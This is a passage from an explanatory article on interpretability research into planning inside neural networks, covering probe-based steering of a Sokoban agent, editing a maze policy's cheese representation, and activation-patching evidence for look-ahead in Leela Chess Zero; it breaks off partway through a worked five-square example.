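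A set of corridor levels provides more evidence about the method. A box and a target lie at the far end of a corridor, and another target lies in its mouth with a second box right next to it. Pushing the second box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with corridors two squares long without any extra thinking steps. To solve at least half, it needed two thinking steps at length 10 and three at length 14. In the pictures, a chain of arrows for the agent's own path grew back from the far end, and the plan for the second box changed once the chain reached the mouth. A chain growing at a steady rate would take longer to reach the mouth of a longer corridor, which is consistent with the agent needing more thinking steps.

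The researchers also tested copies of the network saved during training. For each copy, they counted how many of 1,000 medium levels it could solve only when given five thinking steps. Copies with better probe scores gained more from the extra time, as we would expect if the network used that time to improve the plan that the probes detect. But many things improve together early in training, so a correlation across copies of one network is weak evidence that one improvement causes another.

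### Steering the agent with a probe's weights

To test whether the policy uses the plan, Bush and colleagues wrote to the network with the same weights they had used to read from it. To mark a square with label *k*, they added the probe's weights for that label to the cell state there:

*g*(new) = *g* + *w*(*k*)

This raises the probe's score for the label by *w*(*k*) · *w*(*k*), which is always positive, so it isn't surprising if the probe now reports that label at that square. The important evidence is what happens at squares the researchers didn't touch and what the agent does.

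They built levels with a short route and a long one. In 200 of them, all the boxes and targets are in one part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In another 200, one box can be pushed to its target by either route. Each set has 25 designs in eight rotations and reflections. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" vector along the short route at every step, and a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had taken it. They counted an attempt as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

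| | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's route. In layer 3 they averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one of the five sets must have succeeded on more than 60% of levels. Apparently almost any disturbance along the short route can sometimes send the agent the other way. But random vectors hardly ever produced the box's route in layer 3, so that result is the most persuasive, even though 80.6% is lower than 98.8%.

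The results for the box's route are weaker in the earlier layers. In layer 1, probe vectors beat random ones by only about 25 percentage points. Yet the 1×1 probes for box pushes scored 0.87 in both layer 1 and layer 3, and did best in layer 2. So a probe's score in a layer is a poor guide to how well an edit there will work. The researchers found the same in other networks. In a DRC with nine layers, the probes for box pushes were somewhat more accurate in layer 8 than in layer 6, but editing layer 6 worked much better. A network may hold copies of its plan in several places and do most of its computation on one of them.

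Some of the difference between layers may also come from the size of the edits, which Bush and colleagues varied in further experiments. Small additions didn't change the plan, and very large ones made the agent less likely to follow the intended route, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Leaving out the "never" vectors reduced success much more for edits to the agent's route than for edits to the box's. The agent's own path seems to depend heavily on which squares are marked as ones to avoid.

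The interventions so far only make the agent play worse, which is easy to do by damaging a network, so the researchers also tested edits meant to help it. They used 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra thinking time. They added a vector marking the target in the corridor's mouth as a square the agent would walk onto, or one marking the nearby box as about to move out of the way, or both. With these edits, the agent solved levels without the extra time. This is harder to dismiss as damage, although a random disturbance might sometimes prevent the fatal first push.

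Which edit worked depended on the layer. In layer 2, marking the agent's path was highly successful, while marking the box did no better than a random vector. In layer 3, marking the box worked much better than marking the path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between the two plans in layer 2, or on the way to layer 3, and revises the box's route in layer 3. Testing this hypothesis would require looking at the connections between the layers.

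### Moving the goal in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) steered a policy without a probe, by looking at its activations to find what to edit. They studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in the 5×5 region at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

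The agent's choice is partly predictable from the maze's layout. Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate at some square. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, which seemed to matter even when the walking distance was the same. Straight-line distance ignores walls, so it should not affect an agent that is only trying to reach the cheese quickly.

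A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. In 11 of them, the researchers saw high activations at the position of the cheese. To test whether this information affected behaviour, they replaced the 11 channels with their values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

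If the channels carried only the cheese's position, the second figure should have been close to zero. A stricter test also gave a weaker result than the researchers expected. They measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes. Swapping in the 11 channels from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed the probabilities by 0.88%, and swapping them in from a maze with the cheese in a random place changed them by 1.26%. Swapping 11 randomly chosen channels changed them by about 0.6%. So the cheese's position makes a difference, but these channels also carry something else that the policy uses. Mini and colleagues note that the channels they picked may have an unusually large influence in general.

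They then wrote in a false cheese position by hand. They set a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 in the layer, to +5.5, and the agent often went to the matching part of the maze. To measure how well this worked, they took the probabilities of the *t* correct moves from the start to the chosen square and calculated

path score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ)^(1/*t*)

On 13×13 mazes without cheese, editing channel 55 gave an average path score of 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. These scores describe a typical single move, not the success rate over a whole path. An agent that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would make ten correct moves in a row only about 1.3% of the time.

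Putting real cheese on the chosen square gave higher scores than any edit, so other parts of the network must also represent the cheese's position. Edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. Sometimes the agent ignored the edit, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

Mini and colleagues also made steering vectors by running the network on a maze with and without the cheese and taking the difference between the activations. Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding it did nothing, although it should have made the agent more likely to go for the cheese if it encoded how much the agent wanted cheese. Subtracting the vector worked in another maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In many mazes, this had the same effect as removing the cheese from the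 picture. The researchers think subtracting the vector mostly hides the cheese from the network at one location, which explains the results better than a change in the agent's motivation would.

### What a successful edit leaves open

The cheese is visible in the input, so the 11 channels show where the agent may be going but not how the network turns that location into a route. The Sokoban probes find the route itself, but the edits don't show how the network built it. The policy would respond to an edited plan in the same way whether the network had extended the original plan square by square or assembled it from familiar patterns, as in the invented example of the two corridor networks.

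The pictures after an edit give a little evidence about how the network forms a plan. When Bush and colleagues marked the start of the long route, arrows also appeared further along it, at squares where they had added nothing. Some process in the network must respond to one part of a plan by filling in others. Identifying that process takes other methods. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for it in the weights, and also compared edits based on probes with edits to whole channels.

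A more basic problem is that an edit can change behaviour through a part of the network that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens with a version of activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with its value from a different run. Here they replace only the part that lies along one direction in activation space. If *v* is a direction of length 1, and *a* and *b* are a component's activations on runs A and B, patching from A into B gives

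*b*(new) = *b* + (*v* · *a* − *v* · *b*) *v*

Even if run B then produces run A's answer, *v* may not be where the network stores the information that differs between the runs.

An invented example shows why this can be wrong. Suppose a component has two activations. The first tracks the concept of interest but affects nothing later in the network. The second would change the output if it moved, but it stays at zero on both runs. The activations are (4, 0) on run A and (0, 0) on run B. Patching the first activation from run A into run B has no effect because nothing later depends on it, and patching the second has no effect because its value is the same on both runs. But patching along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2, changes run B's activations to (2, 2). Because the second activation is now 2 instead of 0, the output changes as if the network used this component to represent the concept.

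Makelov and colleagues call the first kind of direction disconnected and the second dormant. They found such a case in a language model that predicts which of two people in a sentence receives something. Using an automatic search for edits that change the output, they found a single direction in one layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Such a search will select a mixture of disconnected and dormant directions as readily as a real representation.

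In these cases, a component might still represent the concept, but in two places whose effects normally cancel, and patching along one direction would upset the balance. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because their results suggest that such a direction exists in every layer of the relevant type that sits between two components exchanging information. They don't reject patching along directions. In the same task, they found another direction that did represent the names' position, and confirmed it with separate experiments on how the model used it.

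The Sokoban edits are less exposed to this problem because Bush and colleagues chose their vectors to predict the agent's behaviour, not to change it. The problem can still arise, since a probe's weights can include a direction in which the network's activations never normally vary, and adding the vector would move them in that direction. In the cheese experiments, replacing whole channels with their values from another maze keeps each channel within its normal range, but setting one activation to +5.5 by hand may not.

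The algebra suggests testing for this illusion by removing the part of the steering vector that later components ignore and checking whether the rest varies with the concept across ordinary runs. In the invented case, only the second activation would remain, and it is zero on both runs, so it does not vary with the concept. Applying this test to a real network requires knowing which later components read the vector and with what weights.

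## Tracing how information moves between parts of the network

Researchers can find out where information goes inside a network, and which components carry it, by corrupting the information at each location in turn and measuring how much the output changes.

Haoxing Du attempted something similar in *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* (2023), which studied the network in Leela Zero, a Go program and the forerunner of Leela Chess Zero. In a Go ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single stone far away can decide whether the group escapes. People usually read a ladder by imagining the moves one after another, so ladders are a natural place to look for computation about the future. Du found a small set of components that were causally responsible for the network's judgement of ladders. A year later, Jenner and colleagues asked more broadly whether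 Leela Chess Zero uses its own future moves to choose the present one, whatever the tactic.

### Replacing the activations at one square

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn. White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the knight makes the 1st move, the pawn the 2nd and the rook the 3rd. A move's target square is the one where the piece lands.

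Their main method is activation patching, which works as follows.

1. Run the network on the original ("clean") position and note the probability it gives to the best move.
2. Run it on a "corrupted" version, with a small change that makes that move bad. In the example the change is on h6, between the rook's target square and the black king.
3. Run it on the clean position again, but at one square in one layer, replace all 768 activations with those from the corrupted run.
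4. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the new probability with the old one.

If the knight move becomes less likely, the replaced activations must have carried information that differs between the two boards and that the later layers use. With 64 squares and 15 layers, each puzzle has 960 places to test.

Replacing all the activations at a square largely avoids the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues warned about, because every activation takes a value from a real run. The combination is still artificial, since one square's activations come from one board and the other 63 squares' come from another. The method can also miss information that the network stores in two places, because the second copy is left intact.

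Jenner and colleagues measure the effect as a fall in log odds. If *p* is the probability of the best move, then

log odds = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

A move with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 and log odds of 0. Reducing the log odds by 1.88 multiplies the odds by e^(−1.88), or about 0.153, so the new probability is 0.153 / 1.153, or about 13%. The same reduction lowers the probability less for a move that starts at 90%. Its odds fall from 9 to about 1.37, which gives a probability of 58%, so the network would still play it.

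### Finding puzzles that need look-ahead

Even strong human players choose many moves without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where shallow heuristics fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a best line of play that had to be at least three moves long. They then applied three filters using Little Demon 2, a weak network with only 390,000 weights.

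- They dropped a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the best line.
- They dropped it if Leela gave less than 50% to any of those moves.
- They dropped it if the weak network gave less than 50% to the opponent's reply. If the opponent has two good replies, there is no single 3rd move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles were left, or 2.5%. Most of the others had gone because the weak network could solve them.

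The weak network also helped choose the corruptions. For each position, the researchers generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They kept a candidate only if it cut Leela's probability for the best move to below 10% while reducing the weak network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2. A new pawn that attacks the move's target square would usually fail this test, because it also lowers the weak network's odds for the move. They also rejected candidates that greatly improved the player's position, since these often create a better move, such as capturing a misplaced queen. From the rest, they chose the candidate that changed the weak network's move probabilities least.

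Patching with these pairs of boards picks out what Leela computes and the weak network doesn't. That could be look-ahead or a more detailed set of patterns.

### The square where the 3rd move lands

In the early layers, patching necessarily had the largest effect at the corrupted square, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, it had the largest effect at the first move's target square, as expected, because the move's score depends directly on that square.

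In the middle layers, the 3rd move's target square was surprisingly important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average. For comparison, the researchers found the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the corrupted square and the two target squares, and averaged those effects. The average reduction was only 0.55, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 37%. This comparison is deliberately strict, since it uses the most influential of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle.

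In the example, the choice of the knight move depends on information stored at h4, where the rook will land two moves later. The experiment doesn't show what that information is. The activations at h4 might represent the rook's mating move, or only that the square is free and unguarded.

The squares of the second move had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. They also don't know why target squares matter so much more than the squares the pieces start from.

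These are averages, and the effect varies a lot between puzzles. Jenner told Filan (2024), in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, that some puzzles showed essentially no effect even after all the filtering. He looked at some of these by hand and could explain many of them away, but conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers.

### Heads that carry the information

Information at h4 can influence the knight's move only if attention heads carry it to the squares that determine that move's score. Jenner and colleagues therefore patched the output of each of Leela's 360 heads in turn. Patching L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

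A head has one attention weight for each pair of squares, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights. In 29.8% of puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one that moves information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square. The researchers set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

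This is a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one. But in most puzzles the effect was smaller than 1.5, so either other components also carry the information or the choice of move depends less on it.

The researchers also looked for heads that compute the consequences of a future move. They found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. A rook head, for example, connects squares on the same rank or file. If the third move puts a rook on a square, the network might use the rook heads to compute what the rook would attack from there.

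To test this, they took puzzles whose best line was longer than three moves, so that the 3rd move had consequences left to analyze. In the heads matching the piece that makes the 3rd move, they blocked other squares from receiving information from that move's target square, except the square the piece comes from, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In 60% of puzzles, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

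These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. The blocked heads match the piece that will stand on the square later, which is hard to explain if the network only analyzes the pieces where they stand now. The same heads probably also perform many simpler functions, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim to have found all the heads involved.

### Predicting the 3rd move with a probe

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the 3rd move's target square. Whereas the Sokoban probes multiply activations by fixed weights, this one compares two squares, in the same way that a head computes its attention. Let *h*(*y*) be the activations at a candidate square *y*, and *h*(*t*) those at the 1st move's target square. The probe computes

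score(*y*) = (*U* *h*(*y*)) · (*V* *h*(*t*))

where *U* and *V* are learned matrices that each reduce 768 activations to 32 numbers. The square with the highest score is the prediction, and a second probe of the same form then predicts where the piece comes from.

The researchers trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the rest. The probe for the target square was 92% accurate after layer 12, but only 15% accurate on a copy of Leela with random weights. The probe therefore isn't working out the answer entirely by itself, although a baseline trained on the raw board would have shown more directly how much of the answer is easy to get from the position. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one clear continuation.

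Interventions with the probe were inconclusive. Jenner told Filan that subtracting a probe's direction from the activations often harmed Leela's play, but random changes could do similar harm. Bush and colleagues made a Sokoban agent choose different moves by adding a probe's vector, but Jenner's team had no similar result for Leela. The causal evidence in chess comes from patching activations and blocking attention heads.

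### The missing steps

The experiments suggest part of the route that information takes through the network in the example puzzle. By layer 10, the network has stored important information at h4. Rook heads probably help compute what a rook there would do. In layer 12, head L12H12 passes information from h4 to g6, and the last layers turn it into a high score for the knight move.

We don't know how the network singles out h4, what the activations there represent, or how the prospect of checkmate leads it to prefer the knight move. We also don't know why L12H12 connects those two squares. Leela has an extra component, called smolgen, that adjusts each head's attention using activations from the whole board. Jenner and colleagues didn't study how the network computes the resulting attention weights.

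Jenner told Filan about two algorithms that would fit the results. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as a checkmate, and look for a current move that sets it up. Or it might consider several current moves, find a good follow-up to each, and use the follow-ups to evaluate the current moves. The first algorithm resembles backward propagation in Sokoban, and the second is closer to tree search.

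The network doesn't always play a good continuation that it finds. T82, for example, sometimes finds a solution in its middle layers and then overrides it. Later work on BT4 breaks the activations into finer features, which may help show what those at a square like h4 represent.

### Solved puzzles and sacrificed pieces

All these results come from puzzles that Leela solves. Jenner and colleagues chose them because their methods require knowing which future line to look for, and when Leela fails, it might be following any of many wrong lines. The choice is reasonable for showing that look-ahead occurs, but the results can't show how often look-ahead decides a move in an ordinary game, or how it goes wrong.

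Jenner guessed in the interview with Filan that some look-ahead is always going on. In many positions heuristics already find the move, so removing the look-ahead changes nothing. But patching would also have no effect if there were no look-ahead in that position.

The filtering also increased the proportion of puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves have the same target square, from 47% to 83%. This happens when the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it, and the weak network may be especially bad at finding sacrifices.

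The effects were generally weaker in the remaining 17%. For L12H12, zeroing the weight between the 3rd and 1st moves' target squares had less effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights, the reverse of the main result. The main result for this head therefore depends on the sacrifices.

When the first two moves have the same target square, we also can't tell which of them L12H12 is sending information to. Jenner and colleagues tested this in puzzles where the target squares differ. Blocking the connection to the second move's target square had even less effect than blocking the connection to the first's, so the first move is the better candidate.

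### Longer lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments on the same network by sorting puzzles by which moves share a target square. Each move gets a digit for its target square, and squares are numbered in the order they first appear. A sacrifice followed by a move elsewhere is 112, because the first two moves share a target square, and a line with three different target squares is 123.

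Sorting the puzzles this way shows that L12H12 has a narrow role. Patching it reduced the log odds by 0.73 on average in type 112 puzzles, but no head stood out in type 122 or 123 puzzles. Since more than half of the unfiltered Lichess puzzles have different target squares for the first two moves, we don't know which heads would carry the information in most ordinary puzzles. Even among type 112 puzzles, the connection between the two squares mattered more when the line ended in checkmate.

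Cruz also tested the 5th and 7th moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Patching the 5th move's target square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 puzzles and hardly any in 11233 puzzles. The effect was therefore strongest when the opponent's 4th move captured the piece the player had just moved, as in a sacrifice. The effect for the 3rd move followed the same order, strongest in 112, then 123, then 122.

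Cruz concluded that the network reuses similar mechanisms at different distances into the future. If so, that would be evidence against the network using a separate rule for each distance. But the pattern held only partly for the 7th move, and some types of puzzle didn't fit. In type 12334, Cruz expected L12H12 to carry information mainly from the square of the 5th move, but it
carried information from the square of the 3rd move instead.

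Seven moves is probably close to the limit of Leela's look-ahead. In one set of seven-move puzzles, a probe for the 7th move's target square did only slightly better on Leela than on a network with random weights, and patching that square had a small effect.

Probes also predicted the opponent's moves well, although patching the squares involved had little effect. The network seems to hold information about these moves, but these experiments can't show how it uses that information.

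### One line or several

Jenner and colleagues call their finding look-ahead rather than search because they studied only one line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares alternatives.

Cruz looked for alternatives in puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves, A and B, at least 30% probability and confidently predicted how both lines would continue. The two first moves and the two third moves also had to have four different target squares. Of about 4 million Lichess puzzles, 609 met all the conditions.

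Patching the target square of line B's 3rd move often made line A's 1st move more likely, and patching line A's 3rd-move square often did the same for line B's 1st move. So the network seems to hold information about both lines at once, with each line's information supporting its own 1st move. In the puzzles where L12H12 was active, it appeared to carry information back along each line separately.

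This is good evidence that the network considers more than one line, but weaker evidence that it compares them. Probabilities add up to 100%, so lowering B's score automatically raises A's probability. Suppose A and B each have 45% and all other moves together have 10%. If patching lowers B's score by 1 and changes no other score, A's probability rises to about 63%. The network might therefore compare the lines only in the final step, which turns scores into probabilities. Measuring the scores before that step would show whether damaging one line also changes the other's score. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group that Cruz plotted.

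Jenner described a related test to Filan. His team set up a few puzzles in which either of two moves began a winning sequence. Leela's value output still predicted a win when they interfered with one of the moves, but not when they interfered with both, as we'd expect if the network takes the better of two options. The team never turned this into a systematic experiment, because puzzles with the right structure are hard to find automatically.

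### Skill and the depth of the computation

We might expect a network that looks further ahead to rely more on its later layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) provides some evidence on this from Maia-3. Its developers trained this network to imitate human players rather than to win, so it isn't a reinforcement learning policy. One of its inputs sets the rating of the player to imitate, so a researcher can vary the skill while keeping all the weights fixed.

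Litman concentrated on forks in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. The opponent has to deal with the check, and the forking piece then captures the queen. Litman removed each of the network's 128 attention heads in turn, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded the change in the fork's score. The average depth of the computation is then

depth = sum of (layer × size of effect) / sum of (size of effect)

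If one head in layer 2 and another in layer 6 each have an effect of 1, the depth is 4. If the later head's effect grows to 3 while the earlier head's stays the same, the depth rises to 5.

Between the lowest and highest ratings, the depth increased by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for forks by pawns, bishops and rooks. The knight increase came about much as in the invented example, with a head in layer 2 keeping a roughly constant effect while two later heads grew four to eight times stronger and ended up with 30% of the total.

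The shift to later layers at higher ratings doesn't mean that the network looks further ahead, because a layer is a stage of processing and need not correspond to one move of lookahead. Quiet moves, which attack and capture nothing, also shifted to later layers, and so did blunders. The shift was about the same size for checkmates in one, two and three moves.

### Pattern recognition or search

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, forum user p.b. (2024) argued that Leela could produce all of Jenner and colleagues' results by recognizing patterns that span several moves. The network might learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the opposing king is on h8, the queen covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training it would learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4. The pattern would then depend on whether h4 is guarded,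 so patching that square would disrupt the network's choice of move even if the network never worked through the moves.

The two proposed mechanisms generalize differently. An algorithm that steps through moves can handle a combination it has never encountered because it can check the final position, while a stored pattern fails when an unfamiliar piece interferes.

To look for signs of calculation, p.b. tested Leela on composed chess problems, which are designed to be hard to guess. Each of the 1,895 problems had only one winning move, and Leela chose the right first move in just over half of them. Its value output gave a win probability of about 40% on the mates it solved and about 30% on those it missed, but it should have been close to 100% if Leela had calculated the checkmates. Leela also solved longer mates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what p.b. expected from calculation.

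Jenner replied that these problems were probably too hard for Leela, which often found the 1st move because it looked natural, without calculating why the move won. His team had removed such cases by discarding any puzzle where the weak network found the move. On the team's puzzles, patching the 3rd move's target square also lowered the predicted chance of winning, so the value output does depend on that information there. The trend with length may also be specific to composed problems, since BT4 solves fewer mates in five than mates in one.

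Jenner and p.b. agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. Jenner thinks it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of the network's weights store knowledge and patterns. Similarly, p.b. accepts that the results could come from a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps.

Their remaining disagreement is partly about whether a clear boundary exists. Jenner sees a continuous range. A network could learn the g6 pattern for those exact squares, then for its mirror image, then for any piece landing on g6, and so on until the rule is almost a general algorithm. He places Leela somewhere in the middle, and his main evidence of generality is that the attention heads do similar work in many positions. Cruz found signs of similar mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves, but still couldn't say whether they amount to planning or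 sophisticated pattern matching.

In one experiment, p.b. proposed training a network to choose moves and to predict forced checkmates, but leaving one tactical pattern out of the checkmate examples. A network that looks ahead should still predict those mates, because it has learned the moves and can assess where they lead. Jenner expected a narrow pattern to carry over anyway if both outputs shared most of their layers, so success wouldn't show that the network looks ahead. A more direct test would be to find out how the network computes the activations at a square like h4, and whether the same steps produce them when the mate is blocked by a piece that never appeared there in training.

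## Reading a planning algorithm from the weights

Jenner and colleagues couldn't explain how Leela produces the activations at a square like h4. DRC(3,3) is small enough for researchers to look for that kind of explanation in its weights. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of this network, which their group had probed a year earlier, and identified the kernels that build much of a planned route. They describe the result as a partial reverse-engineering, both in this paper and in the version presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

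### Labelling 96 channels

The researchers guessed what each of the network's 96 hidden-state channels stood for and tested each guess. They ended up with seven groups of channels.

| Group | Channels | What the activations mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box off this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
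| Combined path | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Grid next action | 4 | The next move, at the agent's square |
| Pooled next action | 4 | The next move, across the whole board |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups are the 59 path channels, which hold the plan. If the channel for pushing right is active at a square, the plan includes pushing a box right from there, so a planned route appears as a trail of active squares, each pointing to the next. A single path channel carries much the same label that each of Bush and colleagues' probes computed by adding up all 32 channels of a layer.

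The network has short-term and long-term channels for each direction, because two boxes may cross the same square at different times in different directions. The short-term channels cover about the next 10 steps, and the long-term channels cover roughly steps 10 to 50. The researchers scored the channels by AUC, the probability that a channel responds more strongly at a randomly chosen square where the move will happen than at one where it won't. Together, the channels scored above 95% for moves up to 50 steps ahead.

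To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from 5 features of the current board and 12 features of future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 66.4% with the real activations, compared with 20.8% when they used only the current-board features. The current-board baseline is easy to beat, as is the 1×1 probe on raw observations.

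The number 59 is less certain than it looks. The labels are less convincing for the combined path channels, the largest group. Their correlation was 48.0%, not much above the 40.2% for channels with no label. The notes on individual channels also contain many question marks. L2H25 (channel 25 of the hidden state in layer 2, with layers numbered from 0) counts as a combined path channel, but the notes describe it as unclear and suggest that one of its squares may track the value or the time elapsed.

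### Wiping and editing the channels

The researchers tested which channels carry the plan from one move to the next by replacing the activations of a group of channels with those the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting with an empty memory. This removes what the channels built up over earlier moves but keeps what they can compute quickly.

Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To check whether the difference was only due to the number of channels, the researchers also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%.

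The experiment shows that the memory the network needs on medium levels is mostly in the path channels. The figure of 10.5% doesn't mean that the network could do without the other 37 channels, because they include the next-action channels, through which the plan reaches the output. The network recomputes the next-action channels before every move, so it loses little when their old values disappear.

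In a second experiment, the researchers edited channels according to their labels, trying to get the agent to make a move it wouldn't otherwise have made. They did this on 10,000 game steps and compared the results with those of edits based on the probes from their 2024 paper.

| What the researchers edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% |
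| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Box movement, using the probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Agent movement, using the probe | 20.7% |

For box movement, the channels beat the probe by less than the combined margins of error (2.1 and 2.5 points). The gap is large for agent movement, but the channels still succeeded only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute this to having included steps where the agent is pushing a box, when these channels don't control the move.

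A probe can predict well and still be a poor tool for editing activations. Suppose two channels are always active on the same squares, but only the first affects the next move. A probe trained only to predict the move cannot distinguish them, so it may give each a weight of 0.5. When a researcher adds those weights to the activations, half the edit goes into the channel that has no effect on the move. Doubling the edit would change the first channel enough, but it would also change the second, which may feed something unrelated, such as the value estimate. DRC(3,3) has many overlapping channels, so this could happen there. For example, the researchers' notes mark two channels for downward pushes as possible "followers", but the researchers did not measure how much of the gap comes from such channels.

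### From the picture to the first segments

The path channels represent the plan, and we can learn how the network forms it by reading the kernels that feed them. The first of these kernels are in the encoder.

Looking at the encoder's channels one by one would be pointless. The encoder has two convolutional layers with nothing nonlinear between them or after them, so one could mix its 32 channels in almost any way and undo the mixing in the next set of weights without changing what the network does. But several linear steps in a row are equivalent to one. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the encoder's kernels and *W*₃ is the kernel that carries the encoding into a gate, then for a board *x*

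*W*₃ ∗ (*W*₂ ∗ (*W*₁ ∗ *x*)) = (*W*₃ ∗ *W*₂ ∗ *W*₁) ∗ *x*

where ∗ means convolution. The first two kernels are 4 squares wide and the third is 3 wide. Each additional kernel widens the view by one less than its own width, so the combined kernel is 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 squares wide. It connects the colours of the picture directly to a gate, and colours have known meanings. Red pixels are targets, brown ones are boxes and the green one is the agent.

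The combined kernels for the box-movement channels start the plan. In the channels for pushing right, they activate squares to the right of a box, where the box could go, and squares to the left of a target, from which a box could arrive. The exception is one channel that marks only the squares the box and agent occupy. These activations form short path segments, some leading away from boxes and others leading into targets.

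### Extending a path and stopping it

The network joins these stubs using the kernels that connect path channels to one another, both within a layer from one tick to the next and between neighbouring layers. The researchers call these kernels plan extension kernels.

In the right channel, a forward kernel passes activation from each square to the square on its right. If the plan has a box moving right from one square, the kernel extends the plan so that the box also moves right from the next. A backward kernel passes activation from each square to the square on its left. This extends a path away from a target, opposite to the direction the box will travel.

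A turn requires kernels that connect different channels. If a box arrives at a square from the left and then goes down, the down channel at that square must take its activation from the right channel one square to the left. The kernels for turning have smaller weights than those for going straight, so a path turns only when something stops it from going straight.

On their own, the kernels would extend a path through walls and past targets. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative values to the path channels there. In one example, the extension kernels for L1H13, a channel for pushing right, extended the path onto the squares of the box and the target, and negative contributions from the encoder and the target channels cancelled the excess.

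Similar signals remove moves from the plan once the agent has made them. When a new observation shows the agent or a box one square further on, the encoder's kernels detect it there and push the path activation at that square towards zero.

### A five-square illustration

A much simplified model shows how spreading in both directions can build a path and also abandon it. It is an illustration and doesn't use the network's real weights. Take a row of five squares in the channel for pushing right, with a box on square 1 and a target at square 5. On each tick, every square updates at once by the rule

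*p*ₓ = clip(*e*ₓ + 0.5(*p*ₓ₋₁ + *p*ₓ₊₁), −1, 1)

Here *p*ₓ is the activation at square *x*, *e*ₓ is a constant input from the encoder, and "clip" limits values to between −1 and 1. Activations beyond the ends of the row are zero. The box supplies *e*₁ = 0.3, the target supplies *e*₅ = 1, and the other inputs are zero. All activations start at zero. Once the activations have stopped changing, an obstacle appears on square 3 and changes *e*₃ to −2.

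| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open row, tick 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
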